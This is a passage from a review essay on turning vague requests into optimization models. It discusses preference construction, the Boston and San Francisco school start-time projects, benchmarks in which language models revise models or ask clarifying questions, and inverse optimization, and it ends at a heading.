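A project on San Francisco's school-assignment zones ran into two of these problems at once. According to *Optimization Meets Participation*, often no map could satisfy all the ideal constraints, so somebody had to decide which to relax, and the people affected could disagree about that.

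### Preferences that form in the asking

The third kind of change does the most damage to the close-mapping assumption, and psychologists have studied it for decades. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often work out a preference when asked for it, using a method that depends on the question.

His main example is a pair of bets. One gives 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The other gives 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named a selling price for each, they priced the second bet higher about 88% of the time, and so did most of those who had chosen the first. The usual explanation is that people focus more on the chance of winning when they choose, and more on the size of the prize when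 they set a price.

An experiment in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) is closer to optimization because it involves a trade-off between two objectives. One road-safety program would hold yearly casualties to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and another to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the programs, 67% took the first. Other people saw the same figures with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programs equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the first program.

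A modeler needs to know how much weight to give casualties relative to money. The extra $43 million prevents 70 casualties, at about $614,000 each. Most people's choices imply that preventing a casualty is worth more than that, but nearly all the amounts people fill in imply a lower value. Asking people to choose and asking them to fill in an amount are both sensible ways to get a weight, and it's hard to argue that either reveals the true one.

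Consistent answers don't show that people had the preferences before they were asked, either. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked people whether they would buy various goods at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. People with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than people with below-median ones. People still priced the goods in a sensible order, offering more for the better wine. So a system could ask a parent twenty questions and find weights that explain every answer, even though those weights partly reflect the effect of its first question.

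The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people don't make up preferences on the spot but discover underlying ones through practice and feedback, so the odd results fade with experience. That seems plausible for a dispatcher who plans routes every morning, but less so for a parent who will take part in one redesign of the school day. If the preference was there all along, showing the proposals in a different order should affect how long the search takes but not the final choice, whereas if it forms during the search, the order could change the choice too.

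The accuracy limit on translating ambiguous descriptions assumes that the sender already means one particular reading. If the preference forms during the work, the sender doesn't yet mean any of the readings, so even a better translator can't recover the preference from the first message. The system's own proposals help determine which reading the sender settles on.

### Problems that take shape with their solutions

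In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Rittel and the city planner Webber made a broader argument about public policy. They called a problem "tame" if someone can state it in full before solving it, as with a chess puzzle, and "wicked" if nobody can.

Rittel and Webber concluded that the formulation of a wicked problem *is* the problem, and poverty is one of their examples. Poverty may be partly a problem with schools, if people are poor because they lack skills, or a problem with jobs, if the economy is weak. Each explanation points to a remedy, and the remedy determines which facts belong in the description, so a complete description would require a list of all the possible solutions in advance.

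The school problem can grow in the same way. A district worried about the cost of buses can stagger its start times or redraw its attendance zones so that students travel less. The first approach needs a variable for each school's opening time, and the second needs one for each neighborhood's school. A request to "reduce transportation costs" doesn't specify which decision is under consideration, and the district may not know until it has seen what each could achieve. Once the district has settled on three bell times for a fixed list of schools, the problem loses most of its wickedness and becomes much easier to describe.

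Operations research has methods for this stage. She et al. cite work on problem structuring, in which analysts help participants agree on what the problem is before anyone builds a model. They distinguish this work from their own system, AMAO, which tries to recover a problem the user already has in mind.

Interactive multi-objective optimization, a family of methods that alternate between running a solver and getting a person's reactions, allows for unsettled goals to a lesser extent. Miettinen, Ruiz and Wierzbicki (2008), in *Introduction to Multiobjective Optimization*, divide the process into two phases. In the learning phase, the decision-maker looks at varied solutions, sees what must be given up for each gain, and adjusts unrealistic hopes. In the decision phase, they look for the best solution in the region that now interests them.

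For example, a district might begin by hoping for a peak below 2,000 students and an average change below 9 minutes. But getting the peak below 2,000 requires an average change of at least 16.5 minutes, and keeping the average change below 9 minutes means a peak of at least 2,565. After seeing this, the district might settle on 2,453 students and 11.5 minutes, a compromise it had no reason to name at the start. The learning phase leaves this trade-off open, but the objectives and constraints normally stay fixed. It therefore helps a parent who hasn't decided how much disruption is acceptable more than a district that hasn't decided whether to change bell times or school boundaries.

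### What fifteen practitioners described

There is little evidence on how often any of this happens in ordinary projects. The best is an interview study, *It Was a Magical Box* (Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell, 2025), of 15 people who build optimization models in areas such as manufacturing, logistics, healthcare, defense and education. Each had finished at least one real-world project, and six were PhD students. In interviews averaging 44 minutes, participants recalled one or two projects from start to finish, drew the workflow as they talked, and pointed out where it had got stuck. The researchers then coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the codes into 17 themes.

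The participants described six stages: finding out what the problem is, processing data, developing the model, implementing it, validating it and deploying it. They constantly moved back and forth between these stages. Clients' first descriptions were often vague or informal, and sometimes contradictory. A defense engineer said stakeholders would ask for "this to go up or this to go down". A PhD student on an education project said the work involved a lot of figuring out what the client wanted, then translating it into math.

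The knowledge was also spread among business leaders, engineers and end users. What they knew could conflict, and the people with hands-on experience of the process were sometimes the hardest to reach. One software engineer in education said the main difficulty was the number of stakeholders. Even a carefully written message from one person would have missed much of the knowledge needed to build the model.

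An applied scientist in service operations compared the process to a flywheel, in which the team formulates a model, produces a solution, gathers feedback and asks again, "what's really your goal?" Some projects turned out not to be optimization problems. A consultant with more than eleven years of experience said that clients sometimes need a change in a business process instead, which is close to Rittel and Webber's point.

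Two participants mentioned a document that describes the decision problem in natural language. Lawless and colleagues give an example, a tidy paragraph about a company that makes color and black-and-white printers, that looks just like a problem from an autoformulation benchmark. In these projects, though, the document is a product of meetings, site visits and emails. Autoformulation starts from the document, so a benchmark made of such paragraphs leaves out much of the work that comes before it.

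The most emphatic statement in the interviews came from a transportation analyst, who said that "99% of the time, something was not included in the model", and described customers who objected to a solution because of a rule they had never mentioned. Those customers presumably knew the rule all along, and the interviews don't show that clients formed new preferences during the work. The flywheel could involve any of the five kinds of change, and some revisions had nothing to do with goals. One team split its model into stages because the original took over 24 hours to solve. In other projects, the available data changed the question, for instance whether to plan by the day, the week or the month.

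Lawless and colleagues also interviewed only modelers, not managers, domain experts or end users, so a modeler who reports that the client kept changing the requirements may be describing a client who kept correcting the modeler. Six of the participants came through personal connections, and all of them were recalling past projects. Their agreement that first descriptions are inadequate is still convincing because it came from people in quite different industries, but the reasons for the inadequacy are less certain.

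### Boston's schedule and San Francisco's

The two best-known attempts to set school start times by optimization show how much depends on who judges the result. In the winter of 2016, Boston Public Schools launched a national competition to improve its bus routes and realign its start times, and a team from MIT won. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes the team's algorithm, which assigns students to stops, combines the stops into routes and assigns vehicles to the routes. The algorithm helped the district cut its bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017.

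The start times were a separate problem. *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes a model that weighs estimated transportation costs against the district's other priorities. The most prominent of these priorities were later starts for older students, because early bells cut into teenagers' sleep, and fewer late dismissals for elementary schools. The Boston School Committee unanimously approved a policy with similar priorities in December 2017, and the district published a new time for each school. The plan was a large improvement by the Committee's own measures. It would have raised the share of secondary students starting at 8:00 or later from about a quarter to more than nine in ten.

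Families protested almost immediately. Many elementary schools would have opened before 8:00 and sent children home in the early afternoon. Parents objected that they would have to find new childcare or change their working hours, and that young children would have to get up too early. The district withdrew the schedule before the end of the month. Bertsimas later said, in a report by the trade publication K-12 Dive, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture."

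Drossman and colleagues attribute the failure to stakeholders feeling excluded. The district had surveyed families and held meetings before the vote, but answering questions about start times in general is different from seeing 7:30 next to the name of your child's school. The Committee's goals were totals for the whole district, and a total doesn't show how far any one school's start time moves. A parent could support later starts for teenagers and oppose the new time at their own child's school without having changed their mind. In terms of the formula, the Committee had optimized a different set of $U_i$ from the one the families insisted on.

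Two members of the Boston team, Delarue and Martin, then worked with Zhen Lian on San Francisco's schedules, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). Their paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, starts from the premise that policymakers and researchers should depend on each other as little as possible, because policymakers can't explore many ideas if each one has to go through the research team. So the team wrote an algorithm fast enough for interactive use and let the policymakers operate it. UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, describes the tool as a Google spreadsheet in which policymakers ticked boxes for the constraints they wanted and got back the best options.

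The district's new schedule, ready by April 2021, changed the hours of all 133 schools and saved more than $5 million a year in transportation. It also aligned dismissal times at many neighboring elementary schools so that teachers could attend training together, a benefit that neither peak load nor average change measures.

The researchers surveyed parents and staff in 2022, and most of those from elementary schools approved of the changes. The Georgia Tech poster gives an average satisfaction of 3.26, presumably out of 5, across 6,304 responses. Satisfaction differed by group, averaging 3.41 among Asian respondents, 3.24 among white respondents and 2.98 among African American respondents.

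The San Francisco project shows that a large district can adopt an optimized schedule and keep it, but a comparison with Boston can't establish whether the spreadsheet or some other part of the process made that possible. California's law was about to force San Francisco to move some of its schools anyway, whereas Boston could keep its old times. San Francisco also made its changes in the middle of the pandemic, when few families had a normal school routine to defend. Its team had experience from Boston and a faster algorithm. There is no Boston survey to compare with San Francisco's, because no Boston family ever lived with the new schedule. People who have spent a year rearranging their lives around a start time may have come to like it, which would be a preference formed after the decision.

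### Goals that only need recording

Someone who builds planning software could reasonably think this concern about changing goals is overblown. Most optimization models are run repeatedly on problems where the goal hardly changes. A parcel company wants on-time deliveries at low cost from one week to the next. The orders and available vans change every day, but those are data. If someone has written down the objective and the rules properly, the system doesn't need a theory of how preferences form.

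Boston also supports this reply. The district shelved the new start times but kept the same team's routing algorithm, which it used for two years running. The MIT researchers also continued to work on transportation there. Bus routing has a budget, a capacity for each vehicle and someone in the district responsible for it. Families presumably care much less about which bus serves the next stop than about when school starts.

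Even the San Francisco project partly fits the reply. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, an abstract for a talk on the project, Lian writes that the policymakers understood the objectives and constraints but couldn't solve the problem, while the researchers had the algorithms but lacked the insight into policy. On that account, the goals existed and the difficulty was conveying them to the researchers. The transportation analyst's customers, who had rules they hadn't mentioned, fit the same pattern.

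The reply is right about much everyday planning, which suggests that autoformulation should work best for repeated decisions with one owner, a measurable goal and people who have seen many past plans. But it assumes that somebody has already done the recording, and for an established model that was usually a specialist. Autoformulation is supposed to attract newcomers who are building a model for the first time, often for a decision they haven't made before. Stable goals can also hide old disagreements. A rule that has been in the software for ten years may look like a fact about the problem when it is a compromise that two departments reached and could reopen.

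### Tests that hold the target still

Nearly all current tests of interactive systems assume that the goal exists before the conversation starts and doesn't change. In Drossman and colleagues' study, a simulated stakeholder may mention a concern late, but no proposal can change how much that concern matters to the stakeholder.

She et al. state that their dialogue benchmark keeps the intended problem fixed, which lets them separate the benefit of new information from differences between tasks. Ge et al. start with a complete record of each problem, decide which facts could change the model, and hide about half of them, using the same selection for every system. Their benchmark has 100 cases with 178 hidden facts, and the simulated user answers only the question the system has asked.

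This design is reasonable because, without a fixed target, there is no obvious way to score the result or compare two systems fairly. It suits the first two kinds of change, where the person has a stable goal that the system has to find, but it measures the wrong thing for the third. Suppose one system shows a parent three cheap schedules first, another shows three with little disruption, and the parent ends up content with a different schedule each time. If the two schedules had different values under a benchmark's fixed utility function, the benchmark would mark at least one outcome as an error, while a satisfaction survey would mark both as successes. Neither method would measure the system's influence on what the parent wanted.

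A simulated user could be programmed to change its goals during the conversation, for instance by letting the weights in its utility function depend on the proposals it has seen. But the researchers would have to invent the rule for how the weights change, and the results would be only as believable as that rule. Repeating the conversation with real people and changing the order of the proposals would be slower but more informative.

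The conversations also include no disagreement between stakeholders. The simulated principal and coordinator each talk to the agent alone, and each gets a separate score. The agent never has to find one schedule for both, although a real district can adopt only one.

### Benchmarks for revising a model

Since early 2026, researchers have begun to test what happens when requirements change after the first model is built. *EvoOpt-LLM* (2026), which adds constraints to existing linear models, argues that earlier work mostly stops at building a model and gives too little support for updating it.

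*OR-Space* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of this. It turns the 100 IndustryOR problems into folders of business documents, data files and code. In the Build tasks, a language model writes an optimization model from the documents and data. In the Revise tasks, it receives code for the old problem along with new requirements, and must change only what they affect. A revision might add a city to a routing problem or extend a plan from one period to several. An answer counts as correct if its optimal value is within 1% of the reference.

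| Model | Build | Revise | Revise, with all files in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 81% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 80% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 79% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 71% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 45% | – |

Strong models did better at revising than at building, probably because they could see from the old code how the data fitted together. Some weaker models did worse at revising, because they copied parts of the old code that no longer applied. The last column suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in finding and connecting files. Newer models are available and would presumably score higher.

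Across all 20 models in the test, 19.1% of the revisions ran but returned the wrong optimal value. These failures are more worrying than the averages suggest because, unlike a crash, a plan that is optimal for the wrong requirements gives the user no sign of an error. Some of these "wrong" answers may be correct, though, since Zhang and colleagues' audit found faults in half of the original IndustryOR problems. Zhou and colleagues had researchers with operations research experience review the tasks, which should have removed some of those faults.

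Real plans change more than once. *MAPLE* (Chen, Hu and Luo, 2026) presents a benchmark of 15 planning problems, each with an initial request followed by twelve updates. The problems include staff rosters, delivery routes and the placement of computing jobs in a data center. The paper's system, also called MAPLE, stores the program, the accepted plans and the history of updates. If a user asks to keep a customer on the same vehicle as before, the system looks up the vehicle and enforces that assignment in the next search.

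MAPLE got through all 15 sequences. On the problems with a single objective, its plans scored 0.951 on average, where 1 roughly matches the reference. The best of the other systems, a general-purpose agent that also keeps its code and last plan, scored 0.501. But the scoring was strict, giving a system zero for the rest of a sequence after its first rejected answer. Seven of the general-purpose agent's sequences first failed because its output lacked a required field for its reasoning. When Chen and colleagues judged only the plans, its score rose to 0.763. Some of the updates also left the problem's trade-offs unchanged, for example by changing only the units of an objective.

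*RobustOPT* (2026) reports a smaller test on models that protect a plan against uncertain data. The researchers applied 16 change requests to four baseline models. These included requests to raise the level of protection or hold quantities fixed from an earlier plan. All the revised models passed the checks. Each request restated every change made so far, so the system never had to work out whether an old instruction still held.

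These benchmarks are useful for testing the fourth kind of change, a change in circumstances. In each, the user states the change and an evaluator knows what the revised model should achieve. People reacting to a schedule are seldom so explicit. A principal who says of a proposed schedule that 7:50 seems early for the little ones may be adding a constraint, remembering an old concern, or just thinking aloud. The system has to decide which before it edits the model, and none of these benchmarks scores that decision.

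## Asking questions and showing solutions

An experienced modeler who receives a vague request notices that something is missing, finds out what it is, and decides when they know enough to start. Single-shot translation skips these steps and returns a model even when the text doesn't determine one, so the user learns about a gap only if the resulting plan looks wrong. A system can instead ask questions before it models, show the user a plan and wait for objections, or look at the user's past decisions.

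### What an answer is worth

Questions take up the user's time, so it helps to know what an answer would be worth. In the bakery example, wrongly assuming a sales ceiling loses 240 and wrongly assuming a contract loses 60. If the two readings are equally likely, the safer guess is the contract, which loses 30 on average compared with 120 for the ceiling. A reliable answer removes that loss, so it is worth up to 30, and the system should ask if the time the owner spends answering is worth less than that.

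More generally, if $p$ is the probability of a contract, a reliable answer is worth

$$V(p) = \min\big(240p,\; 60(1-p)\big)$$

The answer is worth the most at $p = 0.2$, where its value is 48. The system is less certain of the reading at $p = 0.5$, but the answer is worth only 30 there because the system can make a guess with a fairly low expected loss.

Owners can also be wrong about their own business. Suppose the readings are equally likely and the owner's answer is right 90% of the time, whichever reading is true. Following the answer then loses 15 on average, so the answer is worth 15 instead of 30. If the owner is right less than 80% of the time, the answer is worth nothing, because even after hearing "ceiling" the bakery would do better to plan for a contract. An accurate answer is also worth nothing if it wouldn't change the plan. For example, an owner who knows that the penalty for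 each missing unit is well above 1 doesn't need to look up the exact figure, since the best plan is the same whatever it is.

This gives a stopping rule, which is to stop asking once no remaining question is worth the effort of asking and answering it. Questioning can end too soon under this rule, because two answers may together change the plan when neither would alone. A solver can calculate the losses once somebody has listed the possible readings. Listing them is harder, and most research on clarifying questions is about that step.

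### Finding gaps before modeling

Ge and colleagues built their OR-Clarify benchmark to measure whether a system asks about the right things and stops at the right time. Of its 178 hidden requirements, 75 can change the problem itself, such as whether a courier has to return to the depot. Another 83 are substantial modeling rules, such as whether unmet demand carries a penalty, and 20 are minor. The main score is the share of runs in which a system recovers every requirement in the first two groups, which the researchers call core requirements. To get credit for a requirement, the system must ask about it, or state its assumption for the user to check, before declaring that it is ready to model. A catch-all question such as "Is there anything else?" earns no credit.

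The first test used four language models without any special method. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, recovering all the core requirements in 58.3% of runs with open questions and the same share with multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.5 recovered them all in 44.9% of multiple-choice runs. On average, the models asked only about two to four questions before stopping.

InterOPT, which Ge and colleagues propose, works in two stages. In the first, a language model searches the description and conversation for unresolved points in six categories, including objectives, time boundaries and whether a rule is hard or soft. Each turn, it adds at most three of these points to a running list. In the second stage, the model decides whether to ask a question or stop. If it asks, it first drafts three questions, each about an open item on the list, and selects one.

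All the methods in the next table use the same language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. GATE is an earlier general-purpose method for asking informative questions. The researchers adapted it and two other systems to their test, so the results for these three don't fully measure the original systems.

| Format | Method | All core requirements recovered | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
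| Open | No added method | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Open | Instructions adapted from the school study | 48.9% | 0.64 | 3.8 |
| Open | Separate reviewer before stopping | 49.4% | 0.42 | 5.6 |
| Open | InterOPT | 53.8% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| Open | GATE | 56.0% | 0.41 | 4.8 |
| Open | Interview adapted from ORPilot | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |
| Multiple choice | No added method | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Multiple choice | Separate reviewer before stopping | 51.7% | 0.61 | 2.9 |
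| Multiple choice | InterOPT | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

InterOPT had the best result, 67.5%, but it asked ten questions a run to find fewer than two hidden requirements. Compared with multiple choice alone, it recovered about one more requirement for every 25 extra questions. Some of those questions may have concerned real gaps that the benchmark didn't list. A simpler version, which turned the list of gaps directly into a question, reached 61.5% with 4.9 questions. That is about two thirds of the improvement with a third of the extra questions, and many users would probably prefer it.

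With open questions, the main problem was stopping too early, which happened in 40.6% of InterOPT's runs. The design allows InterOPT to stop while its list still has open items, and it marks an item as asked even if the reply doesn't settle it. Asking more questions didn't fix the problem by itself. The simpler version asked 9.5 open questions a run but recovered all the core requirements in only 50.6% of runs.

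Multiple-choice questions may not offer the right answer. In the format without an added method, none of the three suggested options matched the truth in 132 of 1,129 questions, or about 12%. The user could then write a correction. When the researchers made the user pick the closest option instead, full recovery of the core requirements fell from 50.6% to 44.7%, although they caution that the two versions also asked different questions. Real users might pick the closest option even when they can write their own answer, particularly if they have no settled view.

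The benchmark scores the requirements a system recovers, but nobody builds or solves a model from them. A system therefore gets the same credit for a rule worth thousands as for one that leaves the best plan unchanged. The simulated user also has every answer and never quits, so the test can't show after how many questions a real dispatcher would give up. The results are good evidence that language models stop asking too soon when left to themselves, but much weaker evidence of how many questions a system should ask.

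### Interviews and missing numbers

*ORPilot* puts the questions in a separate interview stage before modeling starts. The interviewer, a language model, asks at most one question per turn and updates a structured summary after each reply. When it considers the objective, decisions, constraints and data needs clear, it shows the summary to the user for correction. A second agent then asks for the data as spreadsheet files.

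One test used a supply network with 50 factories, 50 distribution centers, 500 customers and 500 products, which produced a model with 9.7 million variables. The interviewer had assumed that revenues, production costs and storage limits varied by month and that the facilities started with stock. The user corrected all of this after seeing the summary, so a summary can reveal assumptions that no question covered. But that user evidently knew what a correct model looked like, and a business owner might not notice that the model indexed production cost by month. The user also had to supply 12 data files, which is work that a count of questions doesn't include.

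*ORPilot* reports three large cases of this kind, and all three ended in a working model. Its benchmark scores, such as 75% on IndustryOR with Claude Sonnet 4.6, come from a separate mode without an interview. The best evidence on the interview therefore comes from Ge and colleagues' test, where an adapted version had the highest recovery and the fewest silent assumptions of any method with open questions.

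An earlier study, *Can An LLM Elicit Information From Users In Simple Optimization Modelling Dialogues?* (Abdullin, Molla-Aliod and colleagues, 2025), also tested a language model as an interviewer. GPT-4 interviewed a simulated user about 25 NL4Opt problems, and human raters judged it nearly as successful as an interviewer that had read the problem in advance. But the raters often disagreed with each other, and the simulated user had unusual help. Whenever the interviewer produced a summary, another component compared it with the original problem and told the simulated user what was wrong. Real users have no original text to check against, which is why they need the interview.

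SAILOR, from Sadeghi and colleagues, takes a different approach to noticing gaps: it writes the model first and then looks for numbers it had to invent. The process works like this:

1. A language model translates the vague description into solver code.
2. The system compares each number in the code with the text and marks those with no source.
3. For each invented number, it assumes a wide range of possible values, by default from a hundredth of the guess to a hundred times the guess.
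4. It varies the number within that range and solves the model again to estimate how much the number matters.
5. It asks about the number that scores best on uncertainty and importance, inserts the answer into the code, and solves again.

The loop ends when the system has resolved every number, makes no progress for five rounds, or reaches 30 questions. Checking for unresolved numbers is a good way to find missing parameter values, because a program can't run without them, but it doesn't detect a missing constraint, since the code still runs.

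On the NLP4LP problems, the share of exact matches with the reference value rose from 16.3% with the invented numbers to 87.6% with the true numbers from the answers. On the complex MAMO problems, it rose from 5.7% to 27.0%, compared with 46.0% when the system received the full text from the start. Part of the gain may come from an extra step in which the language model revises its remaining guesses.

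Ranking the questions by importance made almost no difference. The average across the seven datasets was 66.4% with ranking and 66.1% without it. This is probably weak evidence about whether ranking is useful in general. The system could ask up to 30 questions and averaged fewer than six on every dataset, so it could usually ask about everything and the order hardly mattered. The order would matter if a user were willing to answer only two questions.

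The importance score also differs from the value of an answer as calculated for the bakery. The score depends mostly on how much a number changes the optimal value, and a number can do that without changing the plan. The bakery's rent, for example, lowers its profit by the same amount whatever it bakes. Sadeghi and colleagues' benchmark checks the optimal value, so it rewards a question about the rent, even though the owner gains nothing from answering that question.

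### Reacting to a proposed plan

Questions reveal a preference only if the system thinks to ask about it. Showing solutions can reveal preferences it didn't ask about, because people can often recognize a problem they wouldn't have listed. The logistics manager who wants drivers to keep their routes may never be asked about drivers, but would probably object to a plan that reassigns them all.

In *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) studied the approach in meeting scheduling. In a diary study at a large technology company, 64 employees recorded how they arranged 114 meetings. Each wrote a request, received suggested times from an existing calendar tool, and then wrote down any preferences the suggestions brought to mind. The first requests left out the meeting's length 57% of the time and the time frame 28% of the time. Just over half of the later preferences were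 about the day or hour. Others were about breaks between meetings, the relative importance of attendees, or events outside work, such as picking up a child.

The researchers used these findings to build MeetMate. A form collects the attendees, length and time frame, so the system doesn't have to ask for them in conversation. MeetMate then proposes a time, and the user replies in ordinary language. A language model turns each objection into a short program that checks whether a candidate time is acceptable, and adds the program to a list ordered by importance. The solver finds the best remaining time, giving priority to requirements higher on the list. Users can add, remove or reorder requirements at any point, and can introduce kinds of preference the designers didn't plan for if the system has the necessary data.

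Ten people each tried MeetMate for an hour. According to Lawless, they liked its flexibility but found errors hard to fix because they couldn't see the underlying model. They also found it tiresome to specify everything by chat in more complicated situations. Lawless and colleagues conclude that the participants constructed their preferences while using it. Some may have, but a person who sees a suggested time of 3:00 and remembers the school run is noticing a preference they already had. Short sessions like these can't easily distinguish that from forming a new preference.

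Interactive multi-objective methods use reactions more formally. Suppose the school district prefers the base schedule, with a peak load of 25.65 hundred students and an average change of 8.5 minutes, to the schedule that moves Lick, with 19.87 and 16.5. If the district's objective is a weighted sum, then

$$25.65\,\alpha + 8.5\,\beta < 19.87\,\alpha + 16.5\,\beta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\alpha}{\beta} < 1.38$$

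One choice between two schedules has put a limit on the weights, without anyone having to name a number. Further choices narrow the range.

Reactions can also show that the model has the wrong form. Suppose the district prefers the schedule in which only Galileo and Balboa trade places, though no pair of weights makes that schedule optimal. The district may have in mind a limit on the average change, but a system that assumes a weighted sum might treat the district's preferences as inconsistent. The system should ask about limits instead.

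Language models have made it easier to collect such reactions. Ceyhan describes a system, LILO, that converts free-form comments into comparisons between options, fits a statistical model of the person's preferences to those comparisons, and uses the model to decide what to try next. Another system, LISTEN, selects from a large set of exam timetables produced in advance.

However, people can react only to what they see. A manager shown a cost summary that leaves out the drivers has nothing to object to. Some losses don't show even in a complete plan. If the bakery owner's 60 units are a sales ceiling but the system has assumed a contract, the plan of 60 A and 20 B looks reasonable. It earns 340, and the owner can't tell from it that 400 was possible.

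### Plans that are almost optimal

Multi-objective methods require somebody to know the objectives, as *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems* (2021) points out. An older idea tries to get around this. In *The use of optimization models in public-sector planning* (1979), which *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (2025) cites, Brill discussed the role of optimization in decisions where models leave out important concerns. Brill and two colleagues later developed an approach called modeling to generate alternatives. Instead of returning only the best plan, the solver looks for quite different plans that are nearly as good. If $f$ is the cost, $X$ the feasible region and $x^*$ the cheapest plan, it searches the set

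$$W_\varepsilon = \{\, x \in X : f(x) \le (1+\varepsilon)\, f(x^*) \,\}$$

A plan slightly worse on the stated objective may be much better on an unstated one. The logistics manager's three plans cost 100, 102 and 120. With $\varepsilon = 10\%$, the system would show the first two, and the manager could see that spending 2 more leaves most of the drivers where they are, even if nobody had mentioned drivers. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, it would show only the cheapest, which was the worst of the three for this manager.

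The original search method, called hop, skip and jump, finds the cheapest plan and then minimizes the use of whatever that plan relied on, while keeping the cost within the limit. Newer methods try to map the whole near-optimal set. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) does this for supply chains that import fuels made with electricity, accepting every design within 10% of the lowest cost. Because the problem is convex, any mixture of near-optimal designs is also feasible and near-optimal, so once the researchers have found the set's outer boundary, they can generate many alternatives within seconds. School timetables don't have this property because a mixture of two timetables is not a usable timetable.

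Small differences in the objective may not mean much. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), on power networks, notes that near-optimal solutions can differ by considerably less than the uncertainty in the problem's data. If the manager's fuel costs are only accurate to within 5%, a plan that costs 2% more isn't reliably worse.

The difficulty is choosing which alternatives to show. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) mentions problems with several hundred dimensions, but a person can compare perhaps five plans. A system that doesn't know about the drivers could easily pick five plans that differ in warehouse use but disrupt the routes equally. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) similarly argues that the search alone doesn't ensure that the alternatives reflect stakeholders' interests. It proposes combining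 the search with methods that draw out people's objectives, so the system would still need to ask questions.

### Learning from past decisions

A company that has planned deliveries for years has a record of what it chose, and a system could try to infer the objective from that without asking anyone. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, describe the general method as the reverse of ordinary optimization. It takes decisions as input and looks for an objective, constraints or both that would make them optimal, at least approximately. In the simplest case, with a linear cost $c \cdot x$ and an observed decision $x_0$, the task is to find a $c$ such that

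$$c \cdot x_0 \le c \cdot x \quad \text{for every feasible } x$$

Suppose the logistics manager has always chosen the plan that costs 102 over the ones that cost 100 and 120. If the manager minimizes cost plus $w$ times disruption, these choices show only that $w$ is between 1/15 and 1.8, the range in which that plan is optimal. Seeing the same choice for another fifty weeks would not narrow that range, because every weight in it explains the choice equally well. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that repeated observations of one optimal decision do not narrow down the objectives that could explain it.

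Variety in the options helps narrow down $w$. If a road closure raises the cost of the usual plan to 106 one week and the manager still chooses it, $w$ must lie between 0.2 and 1.4. A record of choices made under changing conditions is therefore more informative than a long record of choices made under identical ones.

*Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2018) describes earlier work on cancer therapy, in which researchers used the method to infer the weights of several known medical criteria from a single observation. Optimizing with those weights led to clinically acceptable treatments. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026) applies the method to industrial planners.

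In the cancer study, the researchers already knew which criteria to weigh. Likewise, the system can infer a weight on disruption from the manager's record only if someone has thought of disruption as a possible objective and measured it. Otherwise, when the manager keeps paying 2 too much, the system may conclude that the manager makes mistakes. People do make mistakes, so methods for realistic data have to tolerate some. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015) measures how far each observed decision falls short of optimal under a candidate objective and looks for an objective that keeps this shortfall small. This makes the inference workable, but it can also lead the system to treat a real preference as an error.

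Past behavior can mislead in other ways. The manager may have kept the usual routes because the old software couldn't handle new ones, or because a previous boss insisted. Participants in the diary study described many such gaps between records and preferences, including colleagues whose official working hours were wrong, personal commitments that weren't in the calendar, and blocks of time that looked like meetings but weren't. A system trained on those calendars could learn that somebody likes 8:00 meetings when they were held then only to suit a colleague in another time zone.

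Inverse optimization also needs past decisions made under conditions similar to today's. It suits a parcel company's weekly plans much better than a school district's first redesign of its start times in decades, because the district's past schedules mostly reflect what earlier bus fleets and officials allowed.

### Matching the method to the failure

These approaches reveal different things, so the choice between them depends on why the description falls short.

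| Method | Text fits several models | Objective is unstated | Goal forms during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before modeling | Good, if the system notices the gap | Only if a question happens to touch on it | Weak; the wording may shape the answer |
| Reactions to a plan | Good only if the wrong reading gives a visibly bad plan | Good, if the plan shows the harm | Good, though the order of proposals may matter |
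| Near-optimal alternatives | Weak; all the plans usually share one reading | Good, if one of them happens to do better on it | Good; the person sees a wider choice |
| Past decisions | Sometimes, if records show which rule applied | Gives a weight once someone has named the objective | None |

One question to the bakery owner is enough, and it would be wasteful to wait for the owner to object to a plan. The logistics manager would probably find a first plan more useful than a tenth question. A parent who has never thought about bus costs needs to compare some schedules before a question about trade-offs will make much sense to them.

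It therefore seems sensible to combine questions with reactions by asking about the gaps that are easy to notice, showing a plan early, and treating objections as new information. In the school study, simulated stakeholders reached their best schedule far more often through a conversation of this kind than in a single exchange. Ge and colleagues adapted that study's instructions without its solver, and the resulting system barely beat the baseline. That fits the idea that much of the benefit came from the solver's proposals, although the original instructions were for schools and the test used other problems.

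### Accuracy over several turns

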